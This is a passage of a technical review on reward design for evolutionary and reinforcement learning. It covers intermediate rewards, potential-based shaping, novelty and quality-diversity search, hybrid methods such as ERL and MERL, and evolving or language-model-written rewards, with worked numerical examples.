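Here R_d is the intermediate reward, for example for moving towards the goal, and R_s is the reward for winning or losing. The current generation is t, and the intermediate reward disappears at generation T_t, which Huang and colleagues set to 1,000. In the race, a win is worth 1,000 points before weighting, so it adds nothing at generation 0 and 500 points at generation 500. Training on the race stopped after 1,000 generations, when the intermediate reward ran out, but training on sumo could continue for another 1,000 with only the final result counting.

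Before the competition began, the animals also spent about 100 generations learning to move quickly, in the right direction and without wasting energy. Huang and colleagues report that without this warm-up, the spider could learn to jump over its opponent in the race. They considered this undesirable because ordinary players can't do it and it tended to make the animals' strategies diverge too early. But jumping over an opponent is a good way to reach the line behind it, and it is the kind of unexpected solution that supporters of outcome rewards hope to find. By steering the spider away from it, the warm-up changed the goal as well as helping the search.

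CompetEvo is only indirect evidence about evolutionary methods, because its "generations" are rounds of training with PPO, a policy gradient method. PPO adjusts both the animals' movements and the shape of their legs. Huang and colleagues compared animals whose bodies could change with animals whose bodies were fixed. They did not report a version without the schedule that fades out the intermediate rewards, so the experiment shows that agents can learn under this schedule, but not how much it helped.

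An intermediate reward can fade too late to help selection. Take the earlier example of the lunging robot, which earned 3 points for distance and 1 for staying upright, and the motionless robot, which earned 0 and 10. If the designer weights the upright bonus by κ and distance by 1 − κ, the lunging robot scores 3 − 2κ and the motionless robot scores 10κ. The motionless robot scores higher until κ falls to 0.25, which happens at generation 750 if T_t is 1,000. By then, the population may contain only robots that stand still.

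Scores are comparable only within a generation, where all the variants share the same κ. A genetic algorithm that carries its best policy over to the next generation must therefore score it again under the new weights.

*Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics* (2003) describes an earlier fitness function with the same aim. It deals with the bootstrap problem early in evolution and limits the influence of human assumptions later.

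### Potential-based shaping

Bonuses, stages and fading can all steer the search towards the wrong policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football player that earns points for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this problem.

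The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number according to how promising it looks. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains points by moving to a more promising state and loses them by moving back. With γ = 1, a football player that keeps approaching the ball and retreating gains nothing overall.

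Ng and colleagues proved that this extra reward never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer chooses. Shaping lowers the long-term value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The proof assumes that the task either goes on forever or ends in a state where no more rewards are available. They also proved that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

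"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" gives methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or from a list of subgoals, so much of the information in an ordinary bonus can go into a potential. Such potentials might help evolutionary methods with the bootstrap problem, but they may still carry some risk. The paper's theorem only shows that adding potential-based rewards doesn't change which policy is best, and an evolutionary method also has to choose between policies that are far from the best.

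### Why the safe form does not help selection

An evolutionary method compares total rewards, so what matters is the total of the shaping rewards over an episode. In an episode of three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are:

- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same result for an episode of any length T:

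Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summing from t = 0 to T − 1.

The first term depends on where the episode ends, so it can change which policy is best. Grześ therefore requires the potential to be zero in the state where an episode ends, including when a time limit ends it. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy if every episode starts in the same state.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect selection. The ranking of the policies stays the same, so a genetic algorithm chooses the same parents. An evolution strategy subtracts the mean score, which removes the constant, and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the z-scores and the update stay the same.

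Suppose a robot has three time steps to cross a line three metres away. It gets 1 point for crossing and nothing otherwise. The potential is minus the number of metres left, so Φ(s₀) = −3, and γ is 0.9. Under the first of three policies, the robot stands still. Under the second, it walks one metre and stops. Under the third, it walks one metre per time step and crosses the line.

| Policy | Shaping rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Discounted shaping total | Discounted task reward | Fitness |
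|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.3, 0.3, 3.0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Walks one metre | 1.2, 0.2, 2.0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Crosses the line | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

After the first step, the robot that walks one metre is 0.9 points ahead of the motionless robot, but by the end of the episode their scores are equal. The z-scores are −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 with or without shaping. If no policy in the population crosses the line, shaping raises every score from 0 to 3.00, so selection still has no basis for favouring one policy over another.

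Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that when the only reward is for reaching a goal and the shaping potential is zero at the end of an episode, every episode that misses the goal has the same return. An agent therefore can't use differences in return to tell how far it is from the goal. They discuss reinforcement learning agents, but the problem also applies to evolutionary methods that select only on return, because those methods have no other source of information.

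Changing the potential during training doesn't avoid this problem. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee covers a fixed potential, whereas many newer methods adjust their guidance as learning proceeds. If the designer changes Φ between generations, the constant changes too, but all the variants within a generation still receive the same one.

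To help with the bootstrap problem, an added reward must give different totals to policies that all fail at the task. Potential-based shaping can't do this if the start state is fixed and the final potential is zero. It can affect selection if either condition does not hold, or if selection depends on something other than the discounted total.

### Keeping the final potential

If the designer doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, policies that end in more promising states score higher. In the example, the motionless robot now gets a fitness of 0.81 and the robot that walks one metre gets 1.54. Selection therefore favours walking, even though neither robot crosses the line.

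But this also removes the guarantee. Grześ gives the example of a choice between two end states, where one gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. If γ is greater than about 0.1, the agent prefers the end state that gives no reward.

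This can easily happen by accident, because many robot tasks stop after a fixed number of steps. A program that applies the same shaping formula at every step, including the last, adds a score for the robot's final position. With γ = 1, the fitness is the task reward plus the change in potential from start to finish. Such shaping may well help the search, but as an ordinary bonus to which the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

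A designer who knows the size of the task reward can limit the risk. Suppose success earns 1 point, and a failed attempt earns between 0 and 0.1 points depending on how close it came. No failed attempt can then outscore a successful one, and a policy that always succeeds beats one that sometimes fails. Partial credit can still change the order of less reliable policies. A policy that succeeds 46% of the time and almost succeeds on its other attempts averages about 0.51 points, which beats a policy that succeeds 50% of the time and earns nothing when it fails. But such a reversal can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because the designer is using extra knowledge about the rewards.

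Cipollone and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential to speed up learning. They train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the original rewards and provides the final policy. The shaping can therefore guide exploration without determining that policy, and they report that this greatly reduces the experience needed. The method requires a learner that can learn from another policy's actions, which an evolutionary method that scores whole episodes can't do. The nearest equivalent would be to remove the shaping before the last generations.

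### Different starting states

If episodes start in different states, −Φ(s₀) differs between variants. Suppose some robots start two metres from the line, others start eight metres away, and all of them fail. With the potential from the example, the closer group scores 2 and the further group scores 8. Selection then favours the variants that were given the harder start, regardless of how well they walk.

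The same term can be useful when some variants succeed. If the potential is a good estimate of the reward a policy can expect from each starting state, subtracting it means that a variant with an easy start needs a better result to get the same score. This reduces the noise that lucky starts add to the scores, but it doesn't help the search tell one failed attempt from another. If every variant faces the same set of starting states, the constants are equal again and shaping has no effect.

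### Adding up rewards without discounting

Policy gradient methods usually discount later rewards, but evolutionary methods often use a plain total. A designer who reuses shaping rewards written for a policy gradient method may therefore calculate each one with γ < 1 and then add them up without discounting. With a final potential of zero, the total becomes

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_{T−1})].

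The potentials no longer cancel, and their sum is subtracted from the score, so a policy scores lower the more time it spends in promising states.

The table compares this total with the two calculations above, using the same three policies. It includes the task reward.

| Policy | Discounted total, final potential zero | Discounted total, final potential kept | Plain total, final potential zero |
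|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 3.00 | 0.81 | 3.60 |
| Walks one metre | 3.00 | 1.54 | 3.40 |
| Crosses the line | 3.81 | 3.81 | 4.30 |

Standing still earns a higher undiscounted total than walking one metre. Until some policy crosses the finish line, selection moves the population away from it. In longer episodes, this effect can outweigh the task reward. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a policy whose potential is 1 point higher throughout the episode scores about 10 points lower.

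*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes a related problem with single steps. If the potential is positive, an improvement smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, for example, a robot must raise its potential by about 0.5 in one step to avoid a penalty. Discounting the rewards before adding them up makes up for this over the whole episode, but adding them up without discounting doesn't.

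Using γ = 1 in the shaping formula avoids the error when fitness is an undiscounted total. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines shaping this way and also sets the potential after the last step equal to that of the starting state. The shaping rewards then add up to zero, so every policy keeps its original total. This prevents the harm, but the shaping rewards again give selection no guidance.

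### A learner inside the evolutionary loop

Potential-based shaping can help a method that learns from individual steps. In the three-step example, the first metre earned 1.2 points and standing still earned 0.3, and such a learner can act on this difference before the episode ends. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial value estimates include the potential. In effect, the designer gives the learner a first guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it.

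Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko trained a Q-learner to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential. This gave the best action in every state a shaped value of zero and every other action a negative one. When the initial estimates were zero, the agent learned quickly, although its results took longer to settle. When they were all 1 or all −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. With estimates of 1, the estimate for every untried action was higher than the best action's true shaped value, so the agent kept trying new ones. With estimates of −1, it could settle on a poor action it had tried early.

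If an evolutionary loop contains such a learner, shaping can affect selection indirectly by changing what the learner achieves. Sapora and colleagues used an evolution strategy to search for a good potential function. A reinforcement learning method trained a policy with each candidate function, and the candidate's fitness depended on how efficient the training was. On simulated control tasks, the evolved potentials led to faster training than earlier methods. They also worked better than using the value estimates of an already strong policy as the potential. Sapora and colleagues think this is because those estimates are accurate only in states that a strong policy visits, while a new policy needs guidance in the states where it starts out.

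## The case for rewarding new behaviour instead

Outcome rewards and intermediate rewards both rely on the assumption that a policy with a higher score is a better starting point for further search. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley dispute this. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), they proposed novelty search, which ignores progress and rewards policies for behaving differently from earlier ones.

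A task is deceptive when following higher scores leads away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls outwards. To get free, the wearer must first push both fingers further in, so a score for pulling outwards would penalise that move. They expect ambitious goals to be deceptive more often, because the steps towards them are harder to work out in advance. Their definition depends on whether a reasonable algorithm fails in a reasonable time, so a designer may only discover that a task is deceptive by trying it.

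### A deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot that had a fixed time to drive through a maze. Its fitness was a constant minus its distance from the goal at the end of the episode. This score is an intermediate reward, even though the algorithm calculates it only once, because the robot receives credit for getting closer to the goal as well as for reaching it.

Some of the maze's dead ends run towards the goal, so a robot that drives into one scores well. The real route passes through places much further from the goal, so selection discards robots that start along it and keeps the ones in the dead ends.

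### The novelty score

Novelty search needs a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that summarise what a policy did. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position. The novelty of policy x is its average distance from the k policies with the most similar descriptors:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summing from i = 1 to k.

The neighbours μᵢ come from the current population and an archive of earlier policies. A policy enters the archive if its novelty is above a threshold when it first appears.

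Suppose k is 3 and one robot ends in a dead end two metres from the goal, where its nearest neighbours are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres away. Its novelty is 0.2. Another robot ends nine metres from the goal, with its nearest neighbours 2, 3 and 4 metres away, so its novelty is 3. The first robot wins on closeness to the goal, and the second wins on novelty. (Lehman and Stanley squared the distances, which does not change the order here.)

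As more robots end up in the dead end, stopping there becomes less novel, so the search shifts to other behaviours. Policies that all fail still differ in novelty, so rewarding novelty can help with the bootstrap problem.

### Results in the maze

Lehman and Stanley ran the same genetic algorithm, NEAT, with three ways of scoring policies. NEAT starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They ran each method 40 times on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 episodes per run.

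| Score used for selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average episodes to solve | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Random numbers | 21 | – | 4 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. Rewarding only success in reaching the goal would likely have performed about the same, since selection would have been arbitrary until the first success. Removing the misleading intermediate reward would therefore probably not have been enough to solve the maze.

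Lehman and Stanley designed this maze to be deceptive, so the result shows how badly a reasonable-looking score can fail, but not how often such scores fail in practice.

### Results on walking

In their second task, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk while sensing only whether each foot was touching the ground. Fitness was the square of the distance the robot covered in 15 seconds, which is the kind of aggregate score that supporters of outcome rewards recommend. The novelty descriptor recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once per second.

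Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search walked 6.8. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps. A robot can gain distance by falling forwards, whereas one that starts to swing its legs rhythmically may fall at once and score less. Distance is the final result here, and rewarding it is deceptive, so a designer can't avoid the problem just by refusing to reward intermediate steps.

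This comparison is less clean than the one in the maze because the novelty score used the robot's position throughout the walk, while fitness used only the distance at the end. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding the extra information to fitness would have favoured a particular style of walking. They may be right, but some of novelty search's advantage could still come from that information rather than from rewarding novelty.

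They also warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It does not reward refining a solution once it has found one, so they suggest then improving its most promising policies with an ordinary fitness function.

### Combining novelty and reward

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought novelty search to large neural networks. Their simplest method, NS-ES, is an evolution strategy that replaces reward with novelty. A second method, NSR-ES, gives them equal weight:

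θ ← θ + α · (1/(Nσ)) · Σ ½(Fₙ + Vₙ)εₙ.

Here Fₙ is the reward of variant n and Vₙ is its novelty. The algorithm first converts each set of scores to ranks, so that the set with larger numbers does not dominate. It keeps several parents that share an archive and updates one of them each generation, choosing more novel parents more often.

A third method, NSRA-ES, replaces the equal weights with a weight of w on reward and 1 − w on novelty. It starts with w = 1 and lowers w by 0.05 whenever 50 generations pass without a new best reward. When the reward improves, it raises w by 0.05.

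Conti and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated humanoid with and without a trap, a three-sided enclosure just in front of the starting point. With the trap, the reward was the distance the humanoid moved forwards, so walking into the enclosure increased the reward at first. Without the trap, the reward had several parts, including distance in any direction and energy used. The two columns below therefore show median scores over 10 runs on different scales.

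| Method | No trap | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| ES, reward only | 8,098.5 | 5.3 |
| NS-ES, novelty only | 6,010.5 | 16.5 |
| NSR-ES, equal weights | 6,756.9 | 31.2 |
| NSRA-ES, changing weights | 7,923.1 | 37.1 |

Ordinary ES got stuck in the trap in every run. Novelty alone got the humanoid out, but reward still helped it make progress afterwards. Without the trap, using only novelty lowered the score by 26%, while NSRA-ES did about as well as ordinary ES.

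The three new methods had five parents and ordinary ES had one, so the experiment does not separate the effect of novelty from the effect of having several lineages. Conti and colleagues do not settle this. Restarting the search also gives several attempts, without needing a descriptor. Bai and colleagues describe an evolution strategy with restarts that scored higher than NS-ES and NSR-ES on some Atari games, although it differed from them in other ways too.

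In Conti and colleagues' own tests on the Atari submarine game Seaquest, ordinary ES learned to sit at the bottom shooting fish and never came up for air, with a median score of 960. With novelty alone, the agent learned to surface in all five runs but scored only 1,044.5. NSR-ES scored 2,329.7. NSRA-ES remained stuck at 960 because it changed its weighting, w, too slowly. In 200 generations, w could fall only four times, to 0.8. When Conti and colleagues let w adjust every 10 generations, NSRA-ES matched NSR-ES.

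NSR-ES beat ordinary ES on all five games where ES had got stuck, but did worse on six of the other seven. On the seventh, Montezuma's Revenge, every version had a median score of zero, so searching for new behaviour doesn't guarantee that a policy will find a rare reward.

### Keeping the best policy of each kind

When an algorithm adds novelty and reward together, more of one can make up for less of the other. Quality-diversity search avoids this by comparing each policy only with others that behave similarly. An early version appeared in Lehman and Stanley's *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*.

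The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It divides the possible descriptors into a grid of cells and stores at most one policy in each. The algorithm picks a filled cell at random, mutates its policy and runs the new one for an episode. It stores the new policy if the cell for its descriptor is empty or contains a policy with lower fitness. If the descriptor is the share of time each foot spends on the ground, a fast walker and a slow hopper fall into different cells, so the walker can't displace the hopper.

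In *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) replaced the mutation step of MAP-Elites with 10 generations of an evolution strategy. In one version, the strategy aimed sometimes at reward and sometimes at novelty. They report that the method explored about as well as Conti's algorithms on tasks with strongly deceptive rewards. The stored policies were also useful when a simulated robot lost the use of some joints, because the algorithm could search them for a gait that still worked. The usual version with a genetic algorithm failed at this task.

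### The designer's guess moves to the descriptor

Novelty search requires a designer to decide which differences in behaviour matter, though not which behaviour is good. Conti and colleagues compare choosing an informative descriptor to choosing an informative reward function, since both let the designer add knowledge of the task. Final position worked well as a descriptor in the maze partly because the task was to reach a position.

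When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its fitness, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. That descriptor treats all robots at the same distance from the goal as alike, so a robot on the real route may not count as new if others have reached the same distance in a dead end. Recording final positions less precisely did much less harm. With a four-by-four grid that distinguished only 16 positions, the search took about three times as many episodes but still reliably solved the maze.

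A descriptor can also bring back an intermediate reward by accident. For Atari, Conti and colleagues recorded the console's memory at every step and added up the differences between two games over time. They did not divide by the length of the game, so policies that lasted longer tended to get higher novelty scores. In effect, this rewards survival, much like the walking robot's bonus for staying upright. They kept it because they found it beneficial, but they note that in some cases longer games come with no better, or even worse, performance.

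Defenders of novelty reply that a descriptor needn't be carefully designed. Conti and colleagues point out that nobody chose the contents of the Atari memory to serve as a descriptor, and novelty based on it still helped when combined with reward. An algorithm can also learn the descriptor. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies quality-diversity search to sounds, describes how the AURORA method compresses sensor data from earlier solutions into a descriptor.

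Learning the descriptor reduces the designer's work, but the result then depends on the data. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) searches only among behaviours that a pretrained model can produce, and performance falls when the training data is narrower. Someone must still supply the reward and the descriptor.

### Large behaviour spaces

Novelty search can keep finding new behaviour that has nothing to do with the task if there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space and be rewarded for novelty there. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Fitness-based search solved it in 2 of 100, so they argue that when novelty search fails, the usual approach isn't necessarily a good alternative.

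When Lehman and Stanley lengthened the behaviour descriptor from two numbers to 400, by recording 200 positions per episode in the enclosed maze, performance did not fall significantly. They think this is because NEAT tries simple networks first, and erratic behaviour usually needs a complicated one. An evolution strategy that starts with a large fixed network lacks this safeguard.

Long descriptors are harder for MAP-Elites. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot described by 30 positions, or 60 numbers. Even with two intervals per number, a full grid would have 2⁶⁰ cells, about a billion billion, and many would describe impossible paths. The paper's method uses no grid and favours policies that outperform their neighbours or behave differently from better policies. It beat existing methods on standard tests, including some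 with long descriptors.

*Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) suggests that this only partly solves the problem. On a benchmark with descriptors of 4, 8 and 16 numbers, methods that could calculate how the descriptor changes with the parameters did much better than methods that could not, such as Dominated Novelty Search. Many simulators and games don't provide that information, and not needing it is one of the main reasons to use an evolutionary method.

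Adding detail to a descriptor can also lower the average quality of the policies a search finds. *AutoQD* (2025), which learns descriptors automatically, reports that average quality fell on a two-legged walking task as the descriptor grew from one number to four, though it used only three random seeds. If 20% of the values of each number are compatible with good walking, independently of the others, then 20% of behaviours are compatible with it when the descriptor has one number, but only 0.16% when it has four.

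Lehman and Stanley suggest limiting the space of behaviours by rewarding novelty only in policies that meet a minimum standard. In the open maze, for instance, the algorithm could ignore robots that leave the building. The designer would then have to be sure that the way to the goal never leads outside.

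## The case for using intermediate rewards in learning and final results in selection

An intermediate reward can mislead an evolutionary search because it affects which policies survive. A designer can avoid this by using intermediate rewards to improve policies during training and then selecting policies only by their final results.

In the earlier walking example, distance plus the upright bonus gave the motionless robot 10 points and the lunging robot 4. If the bonus is used only for learning, and fitness measures only distance, the motionless robot scores 0 and the lunging robot 3. The first robots eliminated are therefore those that learned to collect the bonus by standing still, while those that used it to learn balance can go on to walk.

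### Sharing experience with a learner

The hybrid algorithm introduced earlier, Khadka and Tumer's ERL (Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning), partly follows this approach. It selects policies in its population by total reward, while a separate learner trains step by step on the population's stored experience, using the same reward. The learner uses DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a method that can learn from other policies' experience. Every one to ten generations, the algorithm copies the learner's policy into the population, where it competes with the rest. The fittest policies, called the elite, pass to the next generation unchanged.

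Khadka and Tumer tested ERL on balancing a double pendulum. With a reward at every step, ERL and DDPG each solved the task in under 3,000 episodes, while evolution alone took about 22,000. They then gave the whole reward only at the last step of each episode, which could run for 1,000 steps. Evolution alone still took about 22,000 episodes and DDPG failed, but ERL succeeded within 10,000. ERL's learner received rewards with the same delay as DDPG. Khadka and Tumer attribute ERL's success to selection, which filled the learner's store with experience from policies that had earned high totals. On two other tasks, a running cheetah and a swimmer, removing selection cut performance by about 80%.

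Selection also determined which copies of the learner's policies stayed in the population. On the cheetah task, 84% of the copies joined the elite and 2% were discarded at the next selection. On the swimming task, 76% were discarded, and evolution alone did about as well as ERL. Gradient updates sometimes caused problems even on the cheetah task. Leaning forward made the cheetah faster, so the updates made it lean further until it fell over, and later updates often failed to correct this. The population helped in these cases because it still contained policies that leaned less.

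When learning and selection use the same reward, its faults affect both. In Hopper and Walker2D, the robot gets a small reward for every step it survives, and the episode ends if it falls. Evolution alone settled on policies that balanced on the spot. ERL also got stuck there at first but eventually escaped, which Khadka and Tumer credit to the learner's exploration and gradient updates. The survival bonus was part of the fitness, so selection favored policies that exploited it. Learning corrected this behavior, which is the reverse of what the argument for outer selection predicts.

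### Individual rewards and team rewards

MERL, a version of ERL for teams, separates the two rewards completely. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with two rovers that have to observe two sites, A and B. Rover 1 can reach either site but starts closer to B, the only site rover 2 can reach. Each rover's individual reward rises as it approaches the nearest site, which draws rover 1 towards B, but the team succeeds only if rover 1 takes the longer trip to A.

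They compared four ways of training the rovers:

- TD3, an improved version of DDPG, learned nothing useful from the team reward alone, because the rovers almost never earned it.
- TD3 with a mixture of both rewards learned to navigate, but sent rover 1 to B.
- Evolution on the team reward also settled on B, which random policies find far more often than the cooperative plan.
- MERL solved the task. Its learner used only the individual rewards and supplied policies that could navigate, while selection used only the team reward and favoured those that went to the right sites.

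A large enough weight on the team reward would make the cooperative plan best under the mixed reward also. But the learner would still have to find that plan, and a larger weight doesn't make it more likely to do so.

In a harder version, several rovers had to reach a site at the same time to observe it, with the number required ranging from one to seven. MERL beat evolution alone and two multi-agent gradient methods at every number, and the other methods' performance fell quickly once a site needed more than three rovers. Khadka and colleagues also trained one of the gradient methods on the mixed reward with a range of weights, but it made no progress with any of them.

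In these tasks, MERL's learner used a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward ten steps ahead counted for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. This short horizon was enough for an agent to learn to approach a site, and selection was based on whether the whole team ended up in the right places.

The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the rewards. Khadka and colleagues compared MERL with evolution on the team reward and with gradient methods that used a mixed reward. They didn't compare it with a hybrid that, like MERL, had a population, a shared memory and a learner, but used the mixed reward for both learning and selection.

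The MERL experiments tracked how often the learner's policies survived selection. A policy chosen at random had a 47% chance of surviving. In a game where a team chases faster prey, the learner's policies consistently survived more often than that. In the rover tasks they also did so at first, but the advantage faded as their skills spread through the population. In Keep-Away, where an opponent tries to push the team away from a target, selection discarded nearly all of them, and evolution alone slightly outperformed MERL.

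The Keep-Away results support the claim that selection can protect a population from a poor learner. However, the team reward in that game was the sum of the individual rewards, so a conflict between the two was not why the learner's policies failed. The gradient methods struggled against the opponent in this game whichever reward they used. The learner also continued to produce bad policies, although selection kept them out of the population.

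### Why the best reward to learn from may differ from the goal

In ERL and MERL, the learner's reward stays the same however many of its policies selection discards. An outer loop can also change the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave a theoretical reason for doing this. They showed that many reward functions can work better than the obvious one for the task, even on simple problems. Their account, as later papers on reward design use it, amounts to searching for

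R* = argmax_R F(A(R)).

Here R is a candidate reward, A(R) is the policy a particular learner produces when trained on R, and F is the fitness of that policy. The learner never needs access to F.

If the learner always found the policy that earned the most reward, and it trained in the same conditions in which F scored it, no reward could work better than F. A different reward can help only because real learners have limited time, memory and experience. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) is about designing rewards for such "bounded agents".

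In the earlier door example, a random attempt had a 10% chance of managing each of three skills, so it opened the door one time in a thousand. A learner with a lifetime of 500 attempts has a 39% chance of opening the door at least once. If it also gets a reward for touching the handle, it will probably earn that reward within the first few dozen attempts. With a lifetime of a million attempts, it would almost certainly open the door without the handle reward. The best reward therefore depends on how long the learner trains as well as on the task.

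Animals face a similar problem, since reproduction comes too late and too rarely to teach them what to eat. They learn from taste, and natural selection favours tastes that lead to more offspring. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues likewise judge rewards by whether they lead to evolutionary success across environments. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that there is no sharp line between intrinsic rewards, for doing something for its own sake, and extrinsic ones. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the same two-level picture, in which evolutionary learning operates alongside learning from experience, to the idea that a reward signal can express any goal.

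### Evolving the reward

Jaderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game in the video game Quake III Arena, using an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, each agent learned to maximise its own internal reward for events such as capturing a flag. The outer loop replaced weaker agents with better ones and adjusted the agents' internal rewards and training settings, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents.

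Winning is a sound outer score because the rules of the game define it, and collecting internal rewards doesn't raise an agent's score unless it helps the agent win. But the agents also had a new way of choosing actions over several timescales and trained against a varied population, so we can't tell from their win rate how much the evolved rewards contributed.

In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) evolved the weights in the standard rewards for four simulated robot tasks. The humanoid's reward, for example, combines speed, survival, effort and impact. Their method, AutoRL, trained up to 1,000 agents per experiment, each with different weights, and scored each agent's final policy on a simple objective such as distance travelled. It chose new weights using a statistical model of earlier results instead of mutating the best weights, so it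 is evolutionary only in a broad sense.

The control used the same training budget to tune settings such as the learning rate and left the reward unchanged. With SAC (soft actor-critic), a gradient method, AutoRL did better than the control on all four tasks, by a small margin on the simpler ones and by 489% on the humanoid task. With PPO, AutoRL did better on two of the four.

The outer search can also have a bootstrap problem. If every candidate reward produces a policy that fails completely, all the rewards have the same fitness. In an earlier study, Faust's group evolved rewards for robot navigation and scored policies only on whether they reached a goal. Faust and colleagues explain that this worked because many of the goals were nearby and easy to reach. Scores based on distance or height avoid the problem because they can register partial progress, but they no longer measure success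 alone.

### Letting a language model write the reward

Adjusting the weights in a reward function can't add a term that the designer left out. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write complete reward functions as program code.

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the available measurements. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. PPO trains one policy on each function that runs without errors.
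3. A fitness function scores the policies. For most of the tasks it records only success or failure.
4. GPT-4 reads the best reward function, together with a report on its training, and writes 16 new versions.

Each search repeats this for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. They report beating rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks. In their breakdown, the new rewards match or beat the human ones on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure appears to include ties. Still, the PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which should have put the new ones at a disadvantage.

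GPT-4's best reward function from two rounds of 16 did better than its best from 32 written at once, so the improvement didn't come just from trying many candidates. The outer score and the training report therefore helped GPT-4 improve its rewards, although the experiment tested this only over two rounds.

### When the outer score is wrong

An outer loop removes a bad reward only if that reward lowers the outer score. If the outer score rewards the same mistake, selection spreads the mistake, as it did on Hopper. A large search can make this worse because it has more chances to find a policy that exploits a fault in the outer score.

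Faust and colleagues point out that a humanoid can meet the objective of distance travelled by rolling or by running with its arms flailing. They also tried to evolve rewards for getting up from the ground, but neither of the two outer scores they used produced a robot that stood up. With the standard reward as the outer score, the robot repeatedly jumped and fell over. With the height reached as the outer score, it rose steadily but stopped just above kneeling.

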